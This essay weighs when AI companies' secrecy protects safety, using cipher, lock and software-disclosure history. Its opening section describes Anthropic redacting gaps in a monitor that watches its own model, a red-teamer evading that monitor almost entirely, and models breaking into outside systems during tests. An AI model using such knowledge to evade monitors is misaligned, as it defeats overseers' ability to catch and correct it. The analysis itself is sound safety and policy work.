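# When keeping AI system details secret protects safety and when it is only obscurity

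## What AI companies withhold and the ideas needed to judge it

Companies that build large AI models withhold the trained models, the methods that produced them, the workings of the filters and monitors around them, and some of what they learn from tests and accidents. Some of their reasons are commercial, but they also often say that the details would help someone do harm. People who design locks, ciphers and software have argued about such claims since the nineteenth century. They call the weak form *security by obscurity*, which means relying mainly on attackers' ignorance of how a system works to protect it. Such a claim is hard to judge because the reader usually can't see the material in dispute.

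In April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report (a company's written argument about how dangerous its models are) on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only a small set of customers could use. The report discusses software that reads records of the model's work inside the company and flags suspicious actions for people to examine. Anthropic admits that this monitoring has gaps and can be disabled in simple ways. It omitted the details from the public version to keep them out of "future search and training data". The fear is that a later model would learn from the report how to escape the monitor.

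To judge this claim, one would need to know whether the monitor fails against someone who knows the gaps, whether a model could exploit that knowledge or work it out unaided, and whether Anthropic could simply close the gaps. The published text contains partial answers. A staff member of METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitor, and it caught about 0% of attempts that used the best human strategy, so the knowledge is dangerous when a skilled attacker has it. Mythos Preview and earlier models did not name the known weaknesses when Anthropic asked them to guess, which suggests that they lack the knowledge now. But the monitor scored 14 out of 15 against attacks that a model wrote with varying amounts of detail about that best strategy, so the detail seems to have helped the model little. The more capable successors that would train on the report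 might make better use of it. The claim therefore looks plausible for this passage, though outsiders can judge that only because Anthropic published the test results surrounding the cut.

Most of the other redactions (removals of a passage before others see the document) have a different reason. Anthropic says at the outset that it redacts text that would increase "misuse-related risk" or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify doing so. Most of the footnotes that mark cuts give "intellectual property protection" as the reason, while one in the discussion of monitoring gives "public safety considerations". Oddly, the paragraph about leaks into training data ends with an intellectual-property footnote. Perhaps Anthropic cut two things there, or one cut served both purposes.

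*Protective secrecy* is defined by its effect, and *commercial secrecy* by its motive. Secrecy is protective if it leaves less expected harm than disclosure would, whatever the motive. It is commercial if a company withholds information to keep an advantage over competitors. The same secret can be both, and secrecy intended to protect the public may fail to do so.

### What companies keep back

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) observes that AI companies have generally preferred to hide how they collect data and how they train and fine-tune their models. Companies also withhold other kinds of details.

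| Withheld | What it is | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training that make up a model; whoever has them can run and alter the model | Criminals and hostile states; competitors; researchers who want to study the model from the inside |
| Reasoning traces | The text some models write while working towards an answer | Competitors who want to copy the model's abilities; users and researchers checking how it reached an answer |
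| Training methods | The data, tasks and scoring that shape a model | Competitors above all; researchers tracing the causes of bad behaviour |
| Safeguard designs | The workings of filters, monitors and other measures that stop or detect harmful use or behaviour | People trying to get round them; other companies that need similar ones |
| System prompts | Standing instructions that a company places before a conversation | People looking for ways round the instructions; users who want to know what steers the answers |
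| Test questions | The tasks on which a company measures ability or behaviour | Developers who want a high score without the ability; researchers repeating the test |
| Evaluation results | What the tests found, including dangerous abilities | Attackers choosing a model to misuse; customers and regulators |
| Incident reports | Accounts of what went wrong and how the company responded | Attackers, if the gap is still open; other companies with the same gap; the people affected |

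Some companies publish some of these details, including weights. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an *open-weight* model. Everything in the table has both honest and dishonest users, so it is easy to show that someone could misuse a detail. But that is little reason to keep it secret until one weighs what attackers would gain from its publication against what defenders would lose from its secrecy.

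### Kerckhoffs's principle and Shannon's maxim

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. Several were practical needs of the telegraph era, but two are still relevant. In the English version given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), the system must not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy can steal it without causing trouble, and the correspondents must be able to remember the keys without notes and change them easily. The modern statement of *Kerckhoffs's principle* is that a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys. Petitcolas extends the principle to any security system, arguing that each secret is a point where the system might fail, so designers should rely on few secrets and make them easy to replace.

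Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave the idea a mathematical form in 1949. His paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* treats a cipher as a set of transformations, one for each key, so that key *i* turns a message *M* into a cryptogram *E = TᵢM*. Shannon assumes that the enemy knows the whole set and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender chose. This assumption, that "the enemy knows the system being used", is called *Shannon's maxim*.

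Shannon assumed that the codebreaker knows the system, and he anticipated the objection that real codebreakers often don't. He replied that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the system to be discovered eventually. He also pointed out that ignorance of the system can be counted as part of the key, which makes it possible to measure how much secrecy a hidden design adds. Simple substitution, which swaps each letter for another, has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, or 88 bits. Suppose the codebreaker also doesn't know whether the sender used substitution or one of two other standard types, and thinks the three equally likely. Hiding the type then adds log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits, so by this measure a secret choice among familiar designs adds very little to the key.

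A wholly new design may puzzle an enemy for longer than 1.6 bits suggests, though Shannon's only answer is that the enemy will eventually work it out. A large number of keys doesn't guarantee safety either, since he estimated that about 30 letters of cryptogram are in principle enough to solve a simple substitution cipher in English. But a cipher with one fixed transformation and no choice of key has, in his terms, no secrecy at all, because anyone who learns the system can read every message.

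Kerckhoffs and Shannon both tell designers to build a system as though the enemy knew its design. Neither tells designers to publish the design, so they may still keep it secret. Hall and colleagues accept that secrecy can help protect a well-built system, because an attacker must first find out how it works.

### Which AI secrets resemble keys

A door lock shows why it matters whether security depends on a secret design or a secret key. Thousands of doors may have the same model of lock, and anyone can buy one and take it apart. If the lock were safe only while nobody understood its mechanism, a single buyer could learn to open all of those doors, and the maker would have to replace every lock. Lockmakers and cipher designers have both had designs fail this way more than once. A lost key, by contrast, puts only one door at risk, and the owner can change that lock the same day.

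AI companies have replaceable secrets of this kind, such as API keys, which are strings of characters that let a program use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and reached models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it in April 2026 and closed the route the same day.

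Model weights are as valuable as any key and much larger, at several terabytes for a leading model, but a company cannot change them after a leak. It can train a new model, but the thief can keep running the old one. Weights are better compared to the contents of a safe. Kerckhoffs's principle applies to the design of the safe and gives no reason to publish what is inside. Anthropic publishes a list of the controls around its weights, including limits on the rate at which data can leave the network, approval by a second employee, and hardware security keys. A thief who reads the list knows what to expect but still has to get past the controls. Anthropic withholds some particulars, and it states openly that the programme is not meant to stop nation-states or sophisticated insiders.

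Test questions are more like keys, since a company can write new ones after a leak, though this takes work and makes new scores hard to compare with older ones. A company can rewrite a system prompt even faster, but if every customer's conversation starts from the same prompt, one leak exposes them all, as with a lock design. Safeguard designs and training methods fully fit the comparison to lock designs, because competitors or attackers who have learned them will not forget them. Reasoning traces, evaluation results and incident reports are records. The comparison with locks is less useful for these, and secrecy should be judged by what a reader could do with the facts.

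### What a claim of secrecy can mean

When a company says that secrecy protects its system, it may mean that secrecy adds a layer to defences that would hold without it, or that secrecy is the only real defence. It may also be hiding a flaw it has found instead of repairing it. The same sentence in a safety document can describe any of these situations.

Secrecy as an added layer is hard to object to on security grounds, though it still disadvantages the honest users in the table. If secrecy is only an added layer, the system should be weaker but still protected after the secret leaks. Secrecy as the only protection fails this test, and Kerckhoffs warned against it. Hall and colleagues point out that a vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the particular attack someone has found, so hiding it instead of repairing it leaves a malicious party free to discover it independently. Whether to stay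 silent for a fixed time while engineers prepare a repair is a separate and long-running dispute.

The April report does not fit neatly into any one of these categories. Anthropic writes that its mitigations "rely to a significant extent on security by obscurity", which is more useful than the usual denial. It also has other layers of protection, such as human review of code and restrictions on what the model can reach. But the company had patched only some of the new vulnerabilities that the METR staff member found, so at that date it was relying on secrecy instead of repair for the rest. The monitor fails Shannon's standard because it works best against an opponent ignorant of it. Anthropic's defence is that the opponent here, Mythos Preview, does not know the weaknesses and has no feedback from which to learn them. That argument is reasonable for one model at one time, but it will weaken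 as models improve. The company also already uses Mythos Preview heavily to write code on its own systems, where the model might come across descriptions of the monitor.

The opponent in this case is a model, but in many other cases it is a person, and "safety" covers both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, assesses the danger of misuse, in which individuals or small groups use a model to obtain chemical or biological weapons, and of misbehaviour, in which a model itself sabotages the organisation using it. A secret that reduces one danger can increase the other. Hiding how a filter recognises questions about weapons may hinder someone trying to make them, while outsiders who don't know how often a monitor misses a model's bad conduct can't tell whether the model is under control. The April report involves both dangers. It is about misbehaviour but gives misuse as its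 safety reason for redaction, and it redacts a description of the monitor's gaps to keep that information from models.

### From whom companies withhold

A company may let employees and outside reviewers read passages that it removes from the public version of a report. For a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed all the redacted text to its technical employees, an internal review team and METR, and asked the team and METR whether the cuts were appropriate. METR (2026) received an unredacted report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 before writing its review. Publishing a monitor's weaknesses could put them into training data, but showing them to an auditor who keeps them confidential need not. A company that also withholds them from such an auditor therefore needs a reason beyond this risk.

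An auditor's access also has limits. METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and it asks for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public. Independent researchers tend to get less access. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and that some researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings.

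Governments may also lack information that companies withhold. In August 2026, after news that Anthropic's models had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests, Rep. Casar's office (2026) released a letter asking the company to publish the logs and answer questions from members of the US Congress. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026) lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including what task prompts the models received and what their reasoning traces show. Even if publishing the logs were dangerous, that alone would not justify keeping them from legislators, although a company may fear that whatever it tells them will become public. Anthropic has promised to regularly publish what it learns about model behaviour, with "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it".

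The public has to infer what it can from the gaps in what companies publish. In its February report, Anthropic removed an entire appendix, including the title. In its August report, according to The Next Web, it removed all of one incident. Anthropic had given an instance of its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to review the draft. The resulting review, which the company published, ranked that incident among the most informative about the model's alignment and argued that an abstracted version could have been published. A company's own model is an unusual reviewer, but it had access to material that no member of the public had seen. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was moderately reassured by the same report, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

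## What secret locks and ciphers showed

Lockmakers, chip makers and standards bodies have sold or approved products whose safety depended partly on secrecy. Many of their secrets have since come out, so we can check what the secrecy protected, how long it lasted and who was at risk in the meantime.

### Hobbs and the London locks

Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith, came to London for the Great Exhibition of 1851 to promote his employer's locks. That July, in front of witnesses, he opened a Chubb "detector" lock on a strong-room door in about 25 minutes. The detector was a part that jammed the lock if someone lifted a lever too high, so that the owner would later notice the attempt. Hobbs used the jams to learn when he had lifted a lever too far. He then spent about 51 hours over 16 days picking the Bramah lock, which had sat for decades in its maker's shop window beside an offer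 of 200 guineas to anyone who could open it.

Neither mechanism was secret, since both makers held patents and anyone could buy the locks and take them apart. But most customers didn't know that a skilled person could defeat them, and some of Hobbs's contemporaries thought it irresponsible to tell the public. A treatise on locks that Charles Tomlinson edited from Hobbs's material in 1853 answers that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already know more than honest people could teach them. On this view, publication mainly informs buyers, who would otherwise keep trusting weak locks.

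Hobbs had little evidence that burglars really knew the weakness, and he had rival locks to sell. The Bramah lock was also still good for most purposes, since few burglars get 51 undisturbed hours at a door. But his argument holds even if only a few burglars know the weakness, because silence leaves owners who don't know it worse off, provided they can buy something better.

### A transit card with a secret cipher

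The MIFARE Classic is a contactless card that Philips introduced in the mid-1990s and that NXP, the company formed from its chip business, later sold. It used a secret cipher called CRYPTO1. Passengers in London and Boston paid fares with these cards, the Netherlands was introducing them nationally, and many offices used them as door passes. The cipher stayed secret for about thirteen years. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz told a hacker conference in Berlin that they had reconstructed much of it by polishing the chip down layer by layer and photographing the circuits. Researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen worked out the rest by studying the messages between cards and readers.

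The key was only 48 bits long, and faults in the cipher let an attacker find it without even trying every possible key. The Nijmegen group could recover a key in under a second on an ordinary computer, after one or two exchanges with a genuine reader. Someone with the right keys could copy a travel card or a door pass.

NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop the group from publishing. The judge refused in July 2008, holding that freedom of expression protected the article and that any damage would come from the faults in the chip. The article appeared that October. The judge assigned blame sensibly, but the ruling doesn't settle whether publication increased fraud for a time. Operators could not repair the cards already in use and had to replace them, which took years. However, small teams with modest equipment had extracted the cipher, so a criminal group with money could probably have done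 it too.

### TETRA: an 80-bit key with 32 bits of strength

The ciphers in police radios stayed secret for longer. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued the TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio) standard in 1995, and police forces, armies, railways and power companies in more than 100 countries use it. Most of the specification was public, but only manufacturers and a few others who signed a confidentiality agreement could see its four ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023), from the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue, was the first thorough public analysis of TETRA.

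Midnight Blue's researchers started with an ordinary Motorola radio and copies of its software found online. The software contained the ciphers in an encrypted module, which only a protected part of the radio's processor could open. The researchers used a programming flaw to run their own code on the radio, then timed the decryption while clearing chosen parts of the processor's fast memory. From tiny delays, they recovered the module's key a few bits at a time. By Midnight Blue's timeline, the firm first warned the Dutch authorities less than a year after the project began. It then gave manufacturers and users more than a year and a half before it published, and it never released its attack code.

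TEA1 takes an 80-bit key but reduces it to fit a 32-bit register before producing any output. The 2⁸⁰ possible keys therefore lead to at most 2³² starting states, and an eavesdropper needs to find only the state. This makes the search 2⁴⁸ times shorter, a factor of about 280 trillion. If a computer could try all the 32-bit states in one minute, which is roughly what ETSI's own committee chair said of a powerful graphics card, it would need 2⁴⁸ minutes, or 535 million years, for a full 80-bit search.

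| Effective key | Possibilities | Time to try them all at that speed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 1 minute | TEA1 in fact |
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 46 days | MIFARE Classic, without its other faults |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 32 years | TEA4 |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 535 million years | TEA1 as advertised |

On average, an attacker finds the key after trying half the possible keys. The times are only a rough guide, because some ciphers are slower to test than others. An attacker can also divide the work, and ten thousand such computers would try every 56-bit key in little more than a day.

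Those exposed were mainly the operators of pipelines, railways and electricity grids, along with some police and military forces outside Europe. In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, the journalist Zetter asked Brian Murgatroyd, the committee chair, why ETSI had not told them. Murgatroyd replied that the algorithms were private, and that a cipher with 80 bits of real strength could not have been exported. An ETSI spokeswoman added that the vendors knew and could have advised their customers. Murgatroyd thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. His rule of thumb, that computing power doubles every 18 months, implies that a one-minute search in 2023 would have taken about ten weeks in 1998, or a day for a government with a hundred machines. Midnight Blue answered the claim that 32 bits had been enough by running the attack on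 a 1998 laptop.

Export rules explain why the cipher was weak, but not why ETSI hid the weakness. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* points out that a key openly described as 32-bit would have satisfied the same rules. The secrecy kept the cipher's users unaware of the weakness, but it may not have stopped attackers from finding it. According to Crypto Museum, one of the developers says that the reduction in key length was clearly visible in the code, so anyone who had obtained the specification could see it. Meijer and colleagues think it likely that hostile states had obtained it. TEA1 closely fits Kerckhoffs's warning against ciphers that depend on a secret design.

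It fits the rest of TETRA less well. Murgatroyd told Zetter that all the other flaws were in the protocol, which was public. Meijer and colleagues agree that researchers could have found one of the worst flaws without seeing the ciphers, and they speculate that the secrecy discouraged people from studying the system at all. That may be right, but the flaw was still in a public document for over two decades. TEA3 also held up better than many expected. It contains a substitution table with a repeated entry, and a cryptographer told Zetter that this "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and that someone would publish an attack within about a year. Alich and colleagues later found a second oddity, a key register that splits into two smaller ones, but could not turn either into a practical attack.

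### What ETSI published, and the flaws of 2025

In July 2023 ETSI (2023) denied that TEA1 contained a backdoor and said that it knew of no attacks on working networks. As the remedy for TEA1, it recommended end-to-end encryption, an extra layer that scrambles a message all the way from one radio to another. ETSI had already issued three new ciphers, TEA5 to TEA7, and was keeping them secret too, which Murgatroyd said governments had strongly recommended. But in November ETSI (2023) promised to publish all the old and new ciphers, arguing that public scrutiny can uncover flaws before a cipher comes into wide use.

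The ciphers became public in 2024, and ETSI's *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms Specifications* (2025) describes how TEA1 loads its key. Publication soon let Alich and colleagues examine TEA7, the modern counterpart of TEA1, and they report that it accepts a 192-bit key but has an effective strength of only 56 bits. So ETSI had again approved a cipher much weaker than its key length suggests, and buyers could not have known this while the cipher was secret.

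The recommended remedy, end-to-end encryption, had a similar problem. In August 2025 the same three researchers presented six new flaws. According to iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms*, the worst was in an option that used AES-128, a public and well-tested cipher, but deliberately cut the key from 128 bits to 56. The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) adds that attackers could replay old messages. Press reports quoted in Schneier's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* place the weakness in at least one implementation of the ETSI-endorsed solution, so it may not affect every product. But some users who followed the 2023 advice may have paid for a second layer that was also secretly weakened. The strength of AES would not have protected them, because the weakness was in how the product prepared the key.

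### The unexplained seeds

The US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, a common way of signing digital data, show that unexplained secrecy can do damage even when it hides nothing harmful. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of curves in 2000. Each curve is an equation, and a badly chosen one could make signatures easy to forge. To show that nobody had picked the equations by hand, the standard computes part of each from a number called a seed. It uses a hash function, which scrambles the seed so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from a desired curve to a seed that produces it. But someone could still try many seeds and keep one that happened to give a weak curve.

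The seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA) "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Suspicion was reasonable because the NSA put a backdoor into another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026). The most popular innocent explanation was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had hashed joke sentences along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and later forgotten the wording. In 2023 the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could recover the sentences.

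In October 2026 Anthropic's researchers traced the seeds not to sentences but to drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which someone had started from the computer's clock. The program tried successive groups of 20 bytes until one gave an acceptable curve. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure and obtained the same seeds. The seed for the curve P-256 dates from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

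This finding limits how much choice the NSA could have had. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to steer towards a hypothetical class of weak curves, given about 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶. If the NSA could also choose among the first 16 usable results for each second, that adds 4 bits, for a total of 30. It would have had about a trillionth of the options the method needs. Valsorda concludes that this rules the method out, although he still can't explain why the standard omits about half of the seeds that qualify.

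Most specialists had trusted the curves anyway. In Valsorda's view, the harm was that years of speculation damaged wider confidence in sound cryptography. It is unclear whether the NSA was guarding a secret or had lost the records. But explaining the seeds' origin in 2000 would not have helped attackers, because the seeds themselves were public. The designers of a later European set of curves derived their seeds from the digits of π and *e*.

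### Codebreaking and fraud rules

Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, involved two secrets, only one of which lasted through the war. Germany hid the wiring of its military version, but Polish mathematicians worked it out in 1932 and shared their results with Britain and France in 1939. Britain then hid the fact that its codebreakers at Bletchley Park were reading Enigma messages. Thousands of people knew, yet Germany did not find out during the war, and the public learned of it only in the 1970s.

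The British secret was valuable because Germany could easily have responded by changing its machines or procedures. When the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines an Enigma with a fourth rotor in February 1942, without knowing that Britain had broken the old one, Bletchley Park lost that traffic for about ten months. British commanders protected the secret by, for instance, sending aircraft to "discover" ships whose position they already knew. Britain would have gained little from openness. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) cites the legal scholar Peter Swire's similar point that armies don't publish the locations of their land mines because they have little to learn from outsiders.

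Rules for flagging suspicious payments or tax returns are also worth hiding, since a fraudster who knows a threshold can stay below it. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. That rule is public, and enough people split up their deposits to avoid it that Congress made doing so a crime in 1986. By contrast, the Internal Revenue Service keeps secret the formula it uses to score tax returns for audit, as a 1981 law allows. The agency can rebuild the formula from new audits, so a leak would do limited damage. It is hard to say how much fraud the secrecy prevents, because nobody has published the formula and measured the effect.

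Such secrecy also harms people, because those wrongly flagged by a hidden rule cannot easily contest the result. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that flagged people for possible welfare fraud. The state had kept the risk model secret, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour if they knew it. The court found that nobody could check whether the system treated people fairly unless the state disclosed more about it.

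### Blaze and the master key

Hobbs assumed that owners who learned of a weakness could buy a better lock. In 2003 the cryptographer Matt Blaze published a weakness in master-keyed locks, which could not be replaced cheaply. Many offices and apartment buildings use these locks, which open both to a tenant's own key and to a master key that fits every door. Each pin can rest at either of two heights, one for each key, and the lock accepts any mixture of the two. A tenant can therefore copy their own key, change the depth of a single cut, and try each alternative depth until the door opens. This reveals one cut of the master key, and repeating the process reveals the others. With five pins and ten possible depths, this takes at most 5 × 9 = 45 attempts, although there are 100,000 possible keys.

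Shevlane and Dafoe quote Blaze as writing that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys. Giving them up in a large building means new locks and a heavy ring of keys for the caretaker. Some locksmiths told Blaze that people in the trade had known the method for years, which supports Hobbs's claim about rogues. But a method that circulates among locksmiths is less dangerous than one any tenant can read about. Publication helped owners who could afford to change their locks, and it warned the rest about a risk they mostly had to live with. Nobody knows how many burglaries publication caused or prevented, or even how many burglars used master keys before 2003, because such burglaries leave no broken door.

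### Why the cases give no failure rate

Counting these cases can't show that secrecy usually fails, because a secret cipher enters the record when someone breaks it and says so. Researchers have nothing to publish about one that still holds. The public knows about Bletchley Park only because Britain eventually allowed people to talk. Researchers also choose targets they expect to crack. Meijer and colleagues avoided radios that seemed to have the ciphers built into the chip, because extracting them would have taken far more time and money. If every manufacturer had built its radios that way, TETRA might still count as a success for secrecy.

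The cases are better evidence about how secrets get out. CRYPTO1 and the TETRA ciphers were inside millions of devices that anyone could buy and take apart. The British secret and the audit formula stayed with people whose governments could require them to keep quiet. An AI model that runs only on its developer's servers is closer to the audit formula, except that any customer can probe it by sending requests.

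Failures can also go unrecorded. Someone who records TEA1 radio traffic and decrypts it later leaves no trace, so Midnight Blue gives little weight to the lack of known attacks. German officers investigated more than once whether the enemy was reading Enigma and decided each time that it was safe, so they would have listed it among the secrets that had not failed. An owner's report that nobody has exploited the weakness behind a secret is useful evidence only if the owner would have noticed an attack.

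## The dispute over publishing software flaws

Owners of weak locks or MIFARE cards had to buy new ones, but a software company can often send its customers a repair, or *patch*, within weeks. Someone who finds a software flaw can therefore keep it secret temporarily. Researchers and companies have argued for more than thirty years about how long to wait before publishing and who should decide.

### Why researchers began to publish

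In 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US Defense Department responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC accepted private reports of flaws, passed them to software vendors and generally published nothing until a patch existed. Vendors could therefore take as long as they liked to fix a flaw, and researchers complained that some reports went unaddressed for months or years. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people posted flaws in detail, often with an *exploit*, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Researchers who disliked Bugtraq's moderation started another list, Full Disclosure, in 2002.

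The second list was named after *full disclosure*, the practice of publishing everything about a flaw at once, without waiting for a fix. The best argument for the practice is that vendors have little reason to hurry if they expect a flaw to stay secret, because they pay for the repair while customers bear most of the cost of a break-in. Vendors may also deny that there is a problem. After Microsoft dismissed one reported flaw as theoretical, the Boston hacker group L0pht adopted the slogan "Making the theoretical practical since 1992". Publication also lets administrators switch off the faulty feature, watch for attacks and check that the eventual patch works.

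The best reply is that far more people can run an exploit than write one. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, made this case in October 2001 in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. Several worms had just spread across the internet, and Culp argued that researchers had shown the worm writers how to build them. He asked researchers only to stop publishing step-by-step instructions, which administrators don't need in order to protect themselves, and not to stop looking for flaws.

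Code Red, one of these worms, shows why the dispute is hard to settle. On 18 June 2001, eEye, the firm that had found the flaw, described it publicly and Microsoft issued a patch. A month later the worm infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, because their owners had not installed the patch. eEye's silence might not have helped, because an attacker can compare a program before and after a patch to see what changed, though in 2001 that took skill and time. Microsoft also had a stake in the dispute, since the worms attacked its products.

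### Lawyers' letters

Some companies threatened the researchers. In 2001 the recording industry warned the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten against presenting a paper on how to defeat its digital watermarks. Hewlett-Packard threatened a small research group, SnoSoft, in 2002 and backed down within days. When Michael Lynn prepared a talk in 2005 on attacking Cisco's routers, Cisco had the pages on it cut out of the conference handbook. Lynn quit his job and gave the talk anyway, and Cisco and his former employer sued.

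In August 2008, three weeks after the court in Arnhem allowed the Nijmegen group to publish its work on MIFARE, a federal judge in Boston barred three MIT students from presenting flaws in the city's fare cards. The conference had already handed out their slides, and the transit authority had attached the students' confidential report to a public court filing. Another judge lifted the order ten days later.

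A company can have a fair complaint, for instance if a researcher breaks a confidentiality agreement or endangers customers. But legal threats work only against people who identify themselves, so they deter honest people from reporting flaws without deterring criminals. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law. Companies can still sue, and the restrictive terms of service that Hall and colleagues found among AI tools also discourage reporting, though less strongly.

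### How a coordinated disclosure works

Most large vendors and researchers now accept a compromise called *coordinated disclosure*, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the system's maker first and the public after a set delay. CERT/CC adopted a 45-day delay in 2000, which it can change in unusual cases. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days in 2014 and added 30 days in 2021 for users to install the patch.

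Suppose Project Zero reports a flaw on 1 March under its 2021 rules. The vendor reproduces the fault, gets an identifying number for it from the public CVE catalogue, and writes and tests a patch. It may give the patch early to companies that build the software into their own products, under an *embargo*, an agreement to say nothing until a set hour. If the vendor releases the patch on 20 April, Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days later, on 20 May. If there is no patch by 30 May, day 90, Project Zero publishes them that day. A vendor that needs up to 14 more days can ask for them, and the details then appear on day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets 7 days instead of 90.

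In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which, within a week of reporting a flaw to the vendor, it also announces the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Companies that build other people's software into their products often pass patches on late, and the announcement is meant to help them prepare. Attackers also learn where to look, but Google judged that this would be of little use to them without the details.

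A deadline constrains the vendor, which can't delay publication past a known date by staying silent. It also constrains the finder, who can't publish early out of annoyance or demand a faster fix than the rule allows. This works only if both believe the deadline will be kept. In January 2015, Project Zero published a Windows flaw on day 90, two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Customers gained nothing from those two days, and Project Zero introduced its 14-day extension the next month. But vendors had learned that the team would enforce its deadline. According to Project Zero, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. Other pressures on vendors also grew in those years, so the deadline may explain only part of the improvement.

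### Does disclosure speed repair and reduce harm?

Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang tested the incentive argument in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after disclosure. On any given day, a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. If the daily chance of a patch did not otherwise change, disclosure would cut an average wait of 100 days to about 40. The data are observational and from the early 2000s, but the effect is large and in the direction supporters of disclosure expected.

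Faster patches don't necessarily reduce break-ins. In 2006 Arora, Telang and Anand Nandkumar studied attacks on *honeypots*, decoy computers that researchers set up to record them. Attacks jumped when a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, which suggests that attackers learned of it from the patch or the announcement. When the flaw was already public, a patch reduced attacks.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla went further and doubted that researchers should look for flaws at all. Let *S* be the damage that attackers do while only they know of a flaw, and *P* the damage between its publication and the time users install the patch. If a researcher publishes, users suffer *P*. If the researcher stays silent, they suffer *S + P*, but only with the probability *p* that an attacker finds the flaw later. Publication is worthwhile if

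*p(S + P) > P*, or equivalently *S/P > (1 − p)/p*.

If *p* is 20%, the secret phase would have to do more than four times as much damage as the public one, and if *p* is 5%, more than 19 times as much. The formula treats each flaw separately, so a steady search might still help by using up the supply of flaws. Rescorla looked for signs of this depletion in four operating systems but couldn't rule out that people were finding flaws at a constant rate, which would suggest that the supply was hardly shrinking.

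That was an absence of evidence, and better data weakened it. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter traced 140 flaws in OpenBSD, a free operating system, to the version in which each first appeared. Of the flaws reported over seven and a half years, 62% were there when the study period began, and people reported these old flaws less and less often. So the supply of flaws can shrink, but slowly, because the median old flaw survived at least 2.6 years into the study period. OpenBSD's developers are unusually careful about security, so other software may improve more slowly or not at all.

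### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Rescorla's *p* is also the main unknown in choosing a deadline, since waiting does little harm if nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often others find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US research institute, obtained data on more than 200 exploits that a private group had kept secret between 2002 and 2016. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile in a year, and that an exploit remains usable for 6.9 years on average. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They found that two or more people independently discovered 15% to 20% of them within a year. For Android, the figure was already 20% after 90 days.

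If we assume a constant rate of discovery, these estimates can be converted into risks over a typical deadline. All the risks are calculated this way except the 90-day Android figure, which was measured.

| Estimate | Found again within 30 days | Found again within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 5.7% a year | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris, 20% a year | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| The same study, Android only | 7.2% | 20% |

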